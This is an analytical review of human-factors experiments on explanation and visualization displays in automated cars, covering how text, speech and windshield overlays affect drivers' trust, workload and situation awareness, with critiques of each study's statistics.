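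The comprehension group also reported the highest workload, on a version of the NASA Task Load Index adapted to driving. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that these participants worked harder to interpret the situation and trusted the car more as a result. But the projection group read the same two lines plus a third, and its workload did not differ reliably from that of the control group or the comprehension group. If the second line took effort to interpret, the projection group should have reported that effort too. Participants rated workload only once, after all six videos, and each person saw only one kind of explanation, so differences between the groups' members may have contributed. Avetisyan and colleagues also say that Koo and colleagues' full sentence produced the greatest workload, but Koo and colleagues only conjectured this and did not measure it.

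To measure awareness, the experimenters stopped each video partway and asked one question for each of Endsley's levels. All the explanation groups scored higher than the control group, but they did not differ reliably from one another. Once people knew the car had detected a running pedestrian, they could probably guess that he meant to cross. So the comprehension group had more trust in the car, but not measurably better awareness than the other explanation groups.

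### A risk of 90 per cent

The wording of the third line may explain why trust did not rise further. The paper's framework defines this level as what would happen if the car did not act as it did, so "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian" is the reason for stopping. But a viewer could easily read it as the risk that remains while the car is stopping, which would make the car seem unsafe. Chen and colleagues had also advised against numerical probabilities.

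An explanation at SAT level 3 would have given the predicted outcome of the car's plan, for example that the pedestrian would cross in front of the car and the car would then drive on. The result is therefore weak evidence against SAT level 3 in cars. The comprehension line also already contained a prediction, since a pedestrian who intends to cross will probably do so. Avetisyan and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and suggest that it made the third line redundant.

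The three messages in Avetisyan and colleagues' experiment are all what Koo and colleagues call "why" messages. One gives a short reason and two give longer ones, but none states the car's action, such as "Stopping". The experiment therefore cannot test Koo and colleagues' finding that students steered better when they heard both the action and the reason than when they heard only the action.

The participants also could not brake or take over, so their trust ratings cannot be compared with whether they relied on the car. They had no non-driving task either. At SAE Level 3 or 4, which the paper is about, a person might be reading when the car stops and might need more help to understand why than someone who can keep watching the road in a 40-second video on a computer.

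For trust calibration, the most important limitation is that the car had a good reason for its behaviour in every video. Participants answered a satisfaction questionnaire item on whether the explanation let them judge when to trust the car and when not to, but their answers were only opinions because the car never deserved distrust. The explanations also contained no errors. In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), with 232 participants, wrong explanations lowered ratings of the car's driving even though the driving was identical.

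### Text, speech or both

Avetisyan and colleagues found that people were significantly more satisfied with the longest explanations, the projection ones, when a voice accompanied the text (p = 0.009). They also conclude that people were more satisfied with text alone for the two shorter explanations, but they report no significant difference between text alone and text plus voice for these. A voice probably helps when there is more text than people can comfortably read during a short event. It also raised awareness scores slightly at all levels (p = 0.040).

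Kim and colleagues' participants tried both forms of delivery and differed in which information they wanted to see and which they wanted to hear.

| Preferred delivery | Detected vehicles | The car's manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Screen and speech | 14 | 10 |
| Speech only | 4 | 9 |
| Screen only | 4 | 3 |

The difference makes sense because another vehicle's position keeps changing and is tedious to describe in words, whereas "we are slowing down" takes one second to say.

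Drivers looked at the screen about as much when they also heard the messages as when they did not. With all four interfaces, they looked at it more than when it showed nothing. Kim and colleagues did not test speech without a screen, so their experiment cannot show how much less drivers would look away from the road with speech alone.

Spoken explanations also require the car to detect events early. In Kim and colleagues' interface, the opening sound lasted 1.2 seconds, the message about the merging vehicle 1.4 and the message about slowing down 1.0, for a total of 3.6 seconds. They started the messages four seconds before the other vehicle began to merge, assuming that the car could recognise that vehicle's indicator or receive a signal from it. In the street with the parked van, the cyclist would have pulled out after three seconds, before messages of this length had finished.

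A short explanation on time is better than a longer one that arrives late. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), an experiment on SAE Level 4 driving, found that people trusted the car more when it explained its actions before taking them than afterwards. Trust ratings did not rise further when the car asked for permission to act.

Another option is to show some of the content and speak the rest. In *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving*, Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024) tested this in a simulator where 41 novices learned race driving by watching an automated car. One group saw the best line through each bend as a green stripe on the track and heard the reasons for it, while another heard both the directions and the reasons. Both groups heard the reasons because the researchers considered this information too complex for simple graphics. They found that the type of information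 and the way it was presented both affected how well people drove afterwards, and they recommend brief explanations in whichever form suits the content.

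## Drawing detections, predictions and the planned path

A spoken message has to name its subject, whereas a drawing on the windscreen can mark it directly, and can mark several things at once. Researchers at Ulm University in Germany have tested such drawings in online experiments published from 2021 onwards. They based the drawings on the processing stages of the car's software (detection, prediction and planning) rather than on the SAT model, so their last stage, the planned path, is SAT level 1 by the Army's definitions. Participants watched videos and imagined sitting in the car, but could not brake or steer.

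The central experiment, *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022), compared every combination of the three stages on the same city drive.

### Colours, symbols and arrows

The researchers filmed a drive through the busy centre of Ulm with a phone on the passenger side. In the video, people cross in front of the car, and near the end a parked vehicle pulls out. To show what the car detected, a neural network assigned each pixel to a class of object, and pedestrians and cyclists were filled in with red, other vehicles with blue and signs with yellow. People the network missed stayed uncoloured, and the colour flickered where the classification was unstable. The researchers left these errors in on purpose. A symbol or a bar can indicate that detection is uncertain, but a flickering patch of red also shows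 which pedestrian the uncertainty concerns.

A second network estimated whether each pedestrian would cross the road. A circle above the pedestrian's head showed the prediction: dark blue for crossing, light blue for staying on the pavement, and yellow for unclear intention. Rows of arrows on the road showed the predicted paths of other vehicles, shading from blue to pink as the prediction became less certain. The same kind of arrows in front of the viewer's own car showed its planned path. The researchers had no network that could work out vehicle paths from a single camera, so they drew all the arrows by hand.

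The networks processed the film afterwards and had no part in steering the car, so the car would avoid a pedestrian the overlay had missed just as smoothly as one it had coloured red.

### Eight versions of one drive

The 216 participants were US residents with a driving licence, on average 26 years old and mostly women. Each watched one of eight versions of the film, ranging from the bare film to one with all three stages, with about 27 people per version. This 2 × 2 × 2 design allows two analyses that the stacked military displays do not. Researchers can compare the roughly 108 people who saw predictions with the 108 who did not, with the other two stages balanced across both groups. They can also test whether the effect of one stage depends on the presence of another.

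| Rating | Stage that made the difference | Average with it | Average without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | Planned path | 3.11 | 3.54 |
| Mental workload (1 to 20) | Predictions | 12.40 | 9.89 |
| "Recognizes all pedestrians" (1 to 7) | Predictions | 4.51 | 5.65 |
| "Recognizes all vehicles" (1 to 7) | Predictions | 5.02 | 5.73 |
| Quality of steering (1 to 7) | Predictions | 5.64 | 5.99 |
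| Too many visualizations (1 to 7) | Predictions | 4.16 | 2.53 |

Showing detections alone had few effects. People who saw them felt less need for further information about what the car perceived (4.33 against 5.28 on a seven-point scale), but their trust and workload did not change. Participants rated their own situation awareness in a questionnaire, and total scores did not differ between the versions, but predictions raised the part of the score for how much attention a situation demands.

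The interactions suggest that the planned path is less useful without the detections. Viewers reported understanding the situation better when the path appeared with the coloured objects than when it appeared without them. The reasons for the car's behaviour also seemed less clear with the path alone and clearer with both. This is plausible, because arrows that stop short of a crossing explain little unless the viewer can see that the car has detected the person on it. None of the drawings shows a reason (SAT level 2), but viewers may have inferred one from the combination.

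These two interactions may be due to chance, however. Colley and colleagues tested seven effects (three single stages and four combinations) on each of about 30 ratings, so about ten of the roughly 210 tests would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The p-values for the two interactions were 0.046 and 0.023. An interaction of all three stages on perceived safety (p = 0.014) is as uncertain and harder to interpret. Viewers felt safest with nothing added to the film or with detections alone, and the other versions followed no obvious order. The effects of predictions on workload (p = 0.001) and on clutter (p < 0.001) are much less likely to be due to chance.

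### Why the predictions did badly

Colley and colleagues suggest that the symbols above pedestrians' heads forced viewers to compare the car's prediction with their own. People who watch a pedestrian at the kerb predict what she will do, usually without noticing, and checking that prediction against the car's takes effort. Some of the symbols were also wrong. A viewer can confirm at a glance that the red patch covers a person, but has to wait a few seconds to find out whether the person crosses.

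Some of the lower ratings may therefore be fair. The network did misjudge pedestrians, and viewers who saw its predictions gave lower ratings to the car's ability to predict them. But these viewers also thought that the car steered less well and recognized fewer signs, although everyone had watched the same drive and the predictions had nothing to do with either ability. Showing the planned path also lowered the rating for sign recognition. Colley and colleagues suggest that this is a halo effect, the tendency to judge one quality of a thing by one's impression of another.

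A flickering symbol can lower a driver's trust in the car's steering without telling her anything about how well the car steers. Her trust might still end up at the right level, but only by luck. An experiment could separate the effect of the drawing from the effect of the errors it shows by presenting the same errors in a tidy drawing and a cluttered one. If steering ratings fell only with the cluttered version, viewers would be reacting to the drawing rather than the errors.

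Despite these results, the 2022 paper recommends showing all three stages together and letting users switch them off, on the grounds that additional information had no significant negative effects. For trust and workload, this holds only when comparing pairs of versions, with 27 people per version. In the far more sensitive comparisons between halves of the sample, predictions raised workload and the planned path lowered trust.

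### The case for overtrust

Colley and colleagues conclude that their data indicate overtrust in automated cars. People who saw the bare film rated the car about as highly as those who saw how it worked, or higher. The researchers reasoned that these people either already had an accurate idea of the car's abilities or trusted a system they did not understand. Because participants reported only a moderate interest in automated cars, the researchers thought it unlikely that they knew much about the technology. They add that several ratings fell when viewers could see the algorithms at work, including their errors.

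This is an inference, because nobody measured how well the car could drive. An average of 3.54 out of 5 is not obviously excessive, and a person can be moderately interested in a technology and still have a reasonable idea of its limits. The results also fit the argument poorly. Trust fell among viewers of the planned path, which the researchers had drawn by hand. If visible errors had corrected overtrust, it should have fallen instead among viewers of the detections and pedestrian symbols, which came from real networks and contained mistakes.

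An earlier experiment on detections alone gives the idea limited support. In *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) showed 41 people a similar three-and-a-half-minute city drive, once without visualization and once with detected objects coloured. One participant wrote that the colours had revealed how bad the recognition was, and that "Without any visualization I definitely trusted the system more". But average trust was almost the same with the colours (3.32) as without them (3.31), and participants rated the car's recognition as better when they could see it, even though the colours flickered. Mental load did not change significantly. Self-rated awareness rose from 16.6 to 21.0 with the colours, although they may only have made people feel better informed.

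The same team had earlier tested the drawings on 32 people in a computer-generated city, where the colouring had no errors. Trust was higher with the full windscreen overlay than with no overlay (5.17 against 4.29), but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). Trust tended to rise when the detections were flawless and stayed level when they contained errors, which is consistent with trust calibration. But the two experiments used different films, people and numbers of displays, so the comparison is only suggestive.

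### Opposite results for the planned path

In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust*, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) dropped the coloured objects and pedestrian symbols and concentrated on paths. They first tested ways to draw a path that becomes less certain the further it reaches into the future. Each of 280 people watched one of 13 two-minute videos set in a simulated city. Twelve videos showed the paths of all vehicles as a line, a double line or a widening cone, with or without a colour gradient from blue to red, and with or without fading. The thirteenth showed no paths.

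None of the drawings changed trust, perceived safety or workload. Fading made the drawings harder to understand, and the single line did best on one measure of understanding. The researchers found no clear winner and did not ask viewers to read the degree of certainty from a drawing, although colour conveys uncertainty best according to the paper's abstract. They chose the coloured line partly because earlier studies had used it.

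In the second experiment, 238 people watched almost seven minutes of real footage from a calmer town. A trained network predicted where other vehicles would be over the next three seconds, and planning software calculated a path for the viewer's own car. One group saw both the predictions and the planned path drawn as lines, one saw only the predictions, one saw only the path, and one saw neither. Because a person was driving, the drawn path showed what the software would have done rather than what the car was about to do.

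This time, people who saw the planned path trusted the car more.

| | 2022 experiment | 2023 experiment with real footage |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Busy city centre | Calmer town |
| Planned path | Arrows drawn by hand | Line calculated by planning software |
| Other drawings in some versions | Coloured objects, pedestrian symbols, other vehicles' paths | Other vehicles' paths |
| Trust with the planned path | 3.11 | 3.71 |
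| Trust without it | 3.54 | 3.41 |

Both experiments asked the same two questions about trust, on the same five-point scale. The effect of the path differed between them by 0.73 points, about four times the standard error implied by the published averages and spreads. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, which probably comes from the films or the drawings. Clutter may be one cause, since half of the people who saw the path in 2022 also saw circles above every pedestrian. The calculated line may also have matched the car's movement better than the hand-drawn arrows did. Colley and colleagues do not discuss the reversal in the later paper. Until someone varies these features separately, it is not safe to claim that showing the planned path raises trust in general.

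Predicted paths of other vehicles also did better in 2023 than in 2022. They did not raise workload, which suggests that the pedestrian symbols had caused the higher workload in 2022. The earlier study could not separate the two effects because its display always showed or hid the paths and symbols together. Viewers who saw predicted paths in 2023 also rated the car's steering higher (5.93 against 5.51), as well as its braking and acceleration (5.67 against 5.24), even though every group watched the same film of a human driving. This looks like the 2022 halo effect in reverse, with a tidier drawing making the same driving seem better.

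The abstract goes further and claims that predictions of other vehicles' paths improved perceived safety. The reported tests do not support this, because neither test reached significance and the result closest to significance (p = 0.05) concerned the car's own path.

### Three days with unstable detections

All of these experiments measured first impressions. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people to watch an eight-minute drive every morning and evening for three days, as if commuting. Each drive covered the same 2.5 kilometres of Ulm, in one direction in the morning and the other in the evening. The overlays showed coloured objects and pedestrian symbols but no planned path. A yellow symbol meant that a pedestrian was about to cross, whereas in 2022 it had meant that the pedestrian's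 intention was unclear.

Trust rose from 3.43 on the first day to 3.78 on the second and 3.92 on the third. Perceived safety rose from 0.94 to 1.60 on a scale from −3 to +3, and participants found the car more predictable. Workload and self-rated awareness did not change.

Half of the participants wrote comments, and ten of these 25 people described errors in the overlays. The overlay had marked a statue as a person, and it had missed a man on a moped until almost the end of a drive. Nine complained of too many colours or of flicker, which gave one of them headaches. Participants ranked the colouring of vehicles first among the drawings, and Jansen and colleagues note that people preferred the drawings that seemed most reliable.

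Jansen and colleagues interpret the rise to mean that seeing the car's uncertainty over several days brings people's expectations closer to its real abilities. Their design cannot establish this, because every participant saw the overlays. People who watched the same six filmed drives without overlays might have come to trust the car just as much. All participants also watched the drives in the same order, so easier traffic on the third day could also explain the rise.

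Familiarity is the obvious alternative explanation, and some participants wrote that they were getting used to the symbols or felt safer with each ride. A simulator study by David Large and colleagues, which the 2025 paper cites, counts against this explanation because trust stayed level over five days of automated driving without displays of uncertainty. But those participants were in a simulator and did other things during the drive, so they are a poor substitute for a control group.

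Trust was slightly higher for the evening films than for the morning ones (3.73 against 3.69), even though participants complained that the evening overlay mistook lights for signs and missed people and bicycles. They also rated the detection of vehicles higher in the evening. The differences are tiny and nobody counted the errors in each film, but these results don't suggest that trust depended on the visible quality of the detections.

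Over three days, the participants saw 15 kilometres of driving without an accident, which is a sensible reason to feel calmer but almost no evidence about rare failures. They also saw the car drive smoothly past people whom its overlay had missed. These misses were harmless in the films because the network was not steering. A viewer who concludes that such misses do not matter would be wrong about a real automated car, which may not brake for a moped rider it misses. The rise in trust could therefore be a step towards overtrust.

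The 2023 paper recommends testing calibration with cars of different ability. *A Transparency Paradox* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), a University of Oxford study, came closer to doing this, but with spoken explanations instead of drawings. Its 39 participants rode as passengers in a virtual-reality simulator. They felt less safe and more anxious when detailed explanations revealed many perception errors instead of a few, so their feelings did respond to the quality of the system. But some perception errors, such as mistaking a van for a bus, hardly affect safety, and losing confidence over those is not calibration either.

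The Ulm group has since added the missing control condition in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026), another three-day online study with 74 people, some of whom never saw an overlay. For others, a program adjusted 16 settings, including whether to show the planned path and how transparent to make the colours, and looked for the combination they rated best. On the first day, ratings were similar with or without an overlay. Further adjustment over the following days improved trust and the other ratings. But if viewers dislike seeing the car's mistakes, the program can raise their ratings by switching off the colours that reveal those mistakes.

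One commuter in the 2025 study wrote that they would have panicked in a real car and wanted to know that they could take the wheel at once. Researchers cannot tell from passive viewing whether such a person would take over, or how well. Testing that requires working controls, as in a simulator experiment that showed drivers the detections and the planned path during silent failures.

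## Leaving out the reasons when time is short

Chen and colleagues gave no data for their suggestion that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action (SAT level 1) and the projected outcome (SAT level 3). They also did not say how short the time would have to be.

Leaving out the reasons makes some sense, because whether to stop a machine depends mostly on what will happen if nobody stops it. A projection shows the operator this directly, while a reason gives her more to read and leaves her to work out the consequences. The machine can work through the reasons itself and display only the result.

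Leaving out a reason saves more time when the reason is long. The longest reasons in the Army's planner would take a driver six seconds to read, whereas "Truck ahead" takes half a second. A reason may not need words. Chen and colleagues describe a proposed map display for unmanned vehicles in which vehicles that can arrive sooner have larger icons, and an icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. An operator could see at a glance why the agent had not chosen the closest vehicle.

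Reasons may also matter less to people who can see the situation for themselves, as Wright and colleagues' second convoy experiment suggested. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues add that in that experiment, the agent's reasons seemed to harm the performance of people who described themselves as prone to complacency.

### A truck across the lane

*The Impact of Transparency on Driver Trust and Reliance*, a Tongji University experiment by Jue Li and colleagues, tested the proposal with 36 drivers, aged 23 to 44, in a fixed simulator of an SAE Level 4 car. One group of 12 saw only the car's current action (SAT level 1), a second group of 12 also saw a projection (SAT levels 1 and 3), and the remaining 12 saw the reason as well (all three levels).

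Each person took two drives on a quiet suburban road at 78 km/h. They worked on the digit-matching task on the centre screen for about 65 seconds. Then the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a truck stopped diagonally across the road. The car beeped, and an animated bird's-eye view of the traffic replaced the digits. The truck was 130 metres ahead in one drive and 260 in the other, so the driver had 6 or 12 seconds before reaching it. If the driver did nothing, the car changed lanes by itself and the digits returned.

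| Measure | SAT level 1 | SAT levels 1 and 3 | SAT levels 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (mean rank) | 18.71 | 45.21 | 45.58 |
| Digit-matching score (mean rank) | 58.63 | 80.25 | 78.63 |
| Workload (mean) | 84.12 | 78.22 | 100.64 |
| Unrequested takeovers in 24 drives | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Trust showed the clearest difference. The researchers ranked all the trust ratings from lowest to highest and averaged the ranks in each group. These averages imply that a randomly chosen drive from the SAT level 1 group would have a lower trust rating than one from either of the other groups about 87% of the time. Adding the reason to the projection made almost no difference to trust.

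The two groups with projections also did better at matching digits and spent a larger share of the time looking at the centre screen. Li and colleagues interpreted both as signs of trust.

Workload was lowest with SAT levels 1 and 3 and highest with all three, as one would expect from the proposal, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.074). These two displays differed by 22 points, or a little over half a standard deviation. An experiment with 12 people per group would detect a true difference of that size only about a quarter of the time. The difference is also hard to interpret because the paper describes a 100-point scale, yet one of the averages is above 100. The weighting must have stretched the scale in a way the paper does not explain.

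The result fits the extra workload that Avetisyan and colleagues found when they added an interpretation to a bare detection. One participant who saw all three levels called the interface a little messy and preferred to look at the road.

Participants took over eight times in 72 drives, although the car never asked them to. Three of these takeovers came from the SAT level 1 group when the truck was 130 metres away, and each of the other five combinations of display and distance had one. These numbers are too small to show an effect. The researchers excluded two of the 38 people they recruited, citing consistent manual driving and technical problems. Consistent manual driving is the clearest example of not relying on the automation, and with only eight takeovers, one person who drove that way could have changed the comparison.

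### Several scores from each person

The three trust ranks average 36.5, which is the average rank for 72 scores. With one score for each of the 36 people, it would be 18.5. The analysis therefore treated each person's two drives as if they came from different people. The digit-matching ranks average 72.5, which implies that 144 scores were treated as independent, four from each person (two drives, each with one stage before the truck and one after it). The published gaze test has the same fault.

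Two ratings from one person give less information than one rating from each of two people, because someone who trusts the car on the first drive will probably trust it on the second. The published tests would be right if each person's scores were unrelated. At the other extreme, if all of a person's scores were identical, each person would count as only one observation. The table gives approximate p-values for both cases, calculated from the published statistics.

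| Measure | p if a person's scores are unrelated | p if a person's scores are identical |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Below 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Digit matching | 0.014 | 0.35 |
| Gaze at the centre screen | 0.004 | 0.25 |
| Workload | 0.074 | 0.28 |

The correct values lie somewhere between the two columns. The difference in trust holds in both columns. The digit-matching result would become non-significant with a correlation as low as roughly 0.14 between one person's scores, and people who are good at such a task in one minute are usually good at it in the next.

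Some of the difference in behaviour between the groups may also have been there from the start, for instance because one group happened to include more people who liked to watch the road. If the displays had changed how people divided their attention, the groups should have been similar before they saw the truck display and different afterwards. But the differences between the groups did not change significantly from one stage to the next. Across all groups, the share of time spent looking at the centre screen rose from 79.0% to 81.1%, which was not significant either.

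The comparison of stages is imperfect because all participants had already seen their group's display once by the start of the second drive. Only the first stage of the first drive shows how the groups behaved before seeing it, and the paper does not report that stage separately. Trust has no baseline because participants rated it only after each drive.

### A hazard the car could handle

Li and colleagues conclude that showing actions and projections "may result in increased trust calibration" without adding to workload. Higher trust was arguably better calibrated in this simulator, because the car handled every event yet average trust was below 5 on a seven-point scale. But since the car never failed, we can't tell from the ratings whether the fuller displays would also have raised trust in a less reliable car.

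The researchers based the hazard on a real collision involving a car with driver assistance. When the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, the car stayed in it, accelerated and hit the truck. The simulated car faced the same scene but changed lanes safely. If it had repeated the real car's mistake in some of the drives, the experiment could have shown whether the participants who saw projections took over only in those drives.

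SAT levels 1 and 3 might well be enough to reveal that mistake. A driver who can see a truck and reads "Accelerating, staying in lane" doesn't need to know the reason. But suppose the car changed lanes only because it was following the vehicle ahead, and had never detected the truck. The action and the projection would both look right, so "Following vehicle ahead" would be the driver's first sign that the car might move back too soon. Leaving out the reason is riskiest when the car does the right thing for the wrong reason, and no driver in the experiment encountered such a case.

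There was also no group that saw only SAT levels 1 and 2, the car's action and the reason for it. Such a group might have trusted the car just as much as people who saw a projection, so the results do not show that projections are better than reasons. They suggest that a reason adds nothing to trust once people have a projection, at least when the cause is a truck in plain view. The projection may also have conveyed the reason, since an animation of the car moving around an obstacle shows why it moves.

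### Was anyone short of time?

The proposal concerns time pressure, but the distance to the truck had no significant effect on any measure. Some participants said in interviews that the two drives were much the same. Even the shorter distance gave drivers a fairly generous six seconds, which the researchers chose because earlier work on takeover requests found it acceptable for people busy with another task. A car braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, stops from 78 km/h in about 29 metres, so a driver could have watched the truck for more than four and a half seconds before braking and still have stopped in time.

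At SAE Level 4, the driver did not have to brake. Chen and colleagues wrote about an operator who needs information to make a decision, whereas these drivers could leave every decision to the car and lose nothing. The experiment therefore tested how the displays affected trust when people had few decisions to make and enough time to make them.

Even so, some of them had trouble reading the display. One participant said he watched the road when the event began, and by the time he tried to assess the interface again it was too late. Several people in the two groups with projections said they had based their decision on the road and paid no attention to exactly what the interface showed. The fuller displays may have reassured them without informing them. If so, the lack of a difference between the two displays is little evidence of how much reasons help someone who reads them.

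### Twelve seconds at a desk

Time pressure did have an effect in an experiment outside driving. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft asked people to accept or reject automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. With 12 seconds to decide instead of 25, participants used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. In the driving experiment, 12 seconds was the low-urgency condition.

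More transparency improved accuracy in this task, but it did not reduce the harm that time pressure caused. That is not a reason to show people less information when they are in a hurry. The results suggest but do not establish that transparency helped about as much at 12 seconds as at 25. If it did, people in a hurry would have done worse with less information.

It is also doubtful that more information slows decisions. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, participants in a similar task decided faster and reported less workload with a large amount of additional information than with a medium amount. The additional information made their decisions more accurate only when the system also recommended an option. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* likewise reports faster correct decisions and lower workload with a more transparent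 display.

By contrast, participants in Stowers and colleagues' experiment took longer with the fullest planner display. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues also describe an experiment on identifying targets in which information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved performance but slowed decisions and raised workload.

A likely explanation is that information saves time when it replaces work the person would otherwise do, such as comparing several vehicles on several criteria, and adds time when it gives her something new to consider. For a driver already looking at the truck, its displayed position would be one more thing to consider. None of these desk experiments isolated the effect of removing reasons while keeping projections, so they are only indirect evidence about Chen and colleagues' proposal.

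### A dangerous car from behind

In another driving experiment from Tongji University, Fang You, Huijun Deng and colleagues (2022) added information in an unusual order, starting with comprehension, then adding projection and finally perception. Their paper, *Research on Transparency Design Based on Shared Situation Awareness in Semi-Automatic Driving*, uses Endsley's levels instead of the SAT model. The 16 participants, eight men and eight women, sat in a simulated SAE Level 2 car that kept to the middle lane of a city street at about 30 km/h. Another car came up fast from behind on the left, straddling the lane line, and overtook.

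The displays were based on Tesla's, which shows surrounding vehicles as grey icons. In the first design, the approaching car's icon stayed red, which the researchers classed as comprehension. In the second, the icon changed from red to yellow to grey as the car passed and drew away, which they classed as projection. The third design added yellow blocks in the left lane to warn of the car before it came into view, which they classed as perception.

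| | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley's levels, as the researchers assigned them | 2 | 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Usability | 5.73 | 6.02 | 6.15 |
| Awareness (share of points on the test) | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Workload | 3.32 | 3.35 | 3.54 |

All three designs include level 2, so the experiment cannot show the effect of leaving it out. The classification is also debatable, because a colour that fades as a car drives away shows the present danger, and a warning about a car still out of sight seems closer to projection than to perception. By the Army's definitions, none of the designs gives a reason for the automated car's behaviour. They show only what the car has detected around it and how dangerous it rates that.

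Of the three items in the usability score, only helpfulness differed significantly between the designs (p = 0.017), and the third design scored higher than the first. The p-value is consistent with an analysis that treated the 48 ratings as independent, although they came from 16 people. That mistake matters less here than in the truck experiment, because each driver tried all three designs and a proper analysis would compare each driver's own ratings. A bigger concern is that the paper does not mention varying the order of the designs. If everyone saw the third design last, they already knew by then that a car would come from behind on the left.

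The published averages also do not match the scales the paper describes. On its usability questionnaire, 1 means strong agreement and 7 strong disagreement, so the third design's average would make it the worst. The researchers probably reversed the scale, because they read higher scores as better and 12 of the 16 drivers preferred the third design. The workload scale supposedly runs from 0 to 100, but on that scale an average of 3.3 would mean almost no effort.

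You et al. say that workload rises as a designer adds information. Some drivers said so in interviews, but average workload rose by only 0.22, about a sixth of a standard deviation, and the paper reports no significant difference. Situation awareness did not improve overall. With the third design, drivers gave the best answers about what would happen next but weaker answers about what was happening at the time.

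The drivers' comments are more useful than the scores. Drivers felt that they had to keep watching when the icon stayed red, which they said could be stressful and tiring, whereas they could tell from a change of colour that the danger had passed. They also liked the early warning, which gives a driver more time to read instead of shortening the message. However, the experimenters had told them to watch the screen, so the results do not show whether a driver watching the road would have noticed either feature. If a car can detect a hazard earlier, its display may not need to leave out the reason. In the truck experiment, detection at 260 metres instead of 130 gave drivers six more seconds, about twelve times as long as it takes to read "Truck ahead".

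## Windshield displays and visual clutter

In the truck experiment, workload was highest with the display that showed the most information, although the difference was not reliable. Adding reasons to the display also added graphics, so the extra effort may have come from thinking about the reasons or from finding and reading the graphics. A designer needs to know which, because leaving information out fixes the first problem, while the second requires clearer graphics.

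### Where the attention goes

A head-up display requires shorter glances than a screen on the centre console, but because its graphics are in the driver's field of view, she may fixate on them and miss what happens behind them. NHTSA describes this drawback in a report on 48 people who drove on public roads. Psychologists call an extreme form of it attentional tunnelling. In an experiment on a simulated road, 62 people controlled their speed equally well however complex the head-up display was. But as the display became more complex, they detected signals on the road less accurately, and the gap in accuracy between the centre and the edges of their view widened. A camera that checks only whether the driver is facing forward would not detect this problem.

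Graphics can also cover real objects. Suppose the image appears to float two metres in front of the driver, as in many current head-up displays. A cyclist 60 centimetres wide and 60 metres away takes up two centimetres at the image's distance. An icon five centimetres wide would hide 1.5 metres of the street where he is riding, and could hide him completely. A thin outline around him would hide almost nothing, but it would have to move with him.

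A map-like picture covers nothing, but the driver must work out which icon stands for which car. Stojmenova Pečečnik, Tomažič and Sodnik (2023), in *Design of head-up display interfaces for automated vehicles*, describe an experiment by von Sawitzky and colleagues in which participants complained that a bird's-eye view or a map did not connect the car directly with its surroundings. But a map can show a car coming up from behind, which a drawing attached to the road ahead can't.

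Displays that mark the road itself still take some effort to use. Stojmenova Pečečnik and colleagues also review an experiment by Feierle and colleagues in which people looked at the road for longer with an augmented-reality display than with a conventional head-up display, but most said the augmented-reality display gave them more details to remember.

Stojmenova Pečečnik and colleagues varied the amount of information separately from the way they drew it. Thirty people used four head-up displays in a simulated car that drove itself for part of the trip and needed a driver for the rest. Two displays showed minimal information. For example, they showed the speed limit only within 150 metres of a junction. The other two always showed the limit, the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle in front. One display of each pair used a small area, with icons for road signs and directions. The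 other used a larger area, with green boxes around the real signs and blue lines on the road to mark the route.

The size of the display area made little difference to driving performance, mental load or usability ratings, but people drove better when the display helped them understand and anticipate events. This is some evidence that the information shown matters more than how it is drawn, though neither way of drawing it was especially cluttered. The fuller displays also showed the speed in red when drivers were speeding and the distance in red when they were too close to the car in front. The measures of performance included keeping to the speed limit and a safe distance, so some of the benefit may have come from these prompts to slow down or drop back.

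### A windshield that explains the drive

In *Catch My Drift*, Lindemann, Lee and Rigoll (2018) tested a much fuller display at the Technical University of Munich. They first surveyed 51 people. More than two thirds wanted the car to mark hazards, explain its behaviour and show its upcoming path, but most did not want to give up a clear view for more information. The researchers dropped the least popular idea, a cone showing the area the sensors covered, and put the fixed panels away from the centre of the driver's view.

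The panels gave the speed, the route, the traffic rules in force, the right of way at the next junction and the time left at a red light. One could explain that the car was going slowly because of potential hazards, and a bar rose as the situation became less predictable for the car. Other graphics appeared on the street itself:

- yellow outlines around possible threats and red ones around direct threats
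- red arrows at junctions, showing where other cars were coming from
- a bar across the road where the car expected to stop after braking hard
- coloured cubes above vehicles and other moving objects that affected the car's decisions
- large copies of stop, yield and priority signs on the road surface.

The display covers all three SAT levels, although the study uses Endsley's levels. The outlines belong to SAT level 1, the explanation for going slowly to SAT level 2, and the expected stopping point at least partly to SAT level 3. Most elements appeared only when they were relevant, and some disappeared when a threat was imminent so that the driver would look at the hazard.

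The 32 participants sat in a simulator with a three-dimensional projection of a city. The simulated car drove itself, and its wheel and pedals had no effect. Each person took four drives of about three minutes, with the display on or off and in clear air or fog that cut visibility to about 50 metres. With the display off, they still saw the speed and the route. The order of the conditions and routes varied. During each drive, the experimenters froze the simulation several times to ask questions such as how many pedestrians were in the scene, why the car had slowed and what it would do next.

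| Measure | Display off | Display on | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score, clear air | 50% | 70% | 0.74 |
| Test score, fog | 39% | 65% | 1.13 |
| Self-rated awareness (1 to 19), clear air | 10.69 | 13.75 | 0.59 |
| Self-rated awareness (1 to 19), fog | 8.28 | 13.38 | 1.49 |
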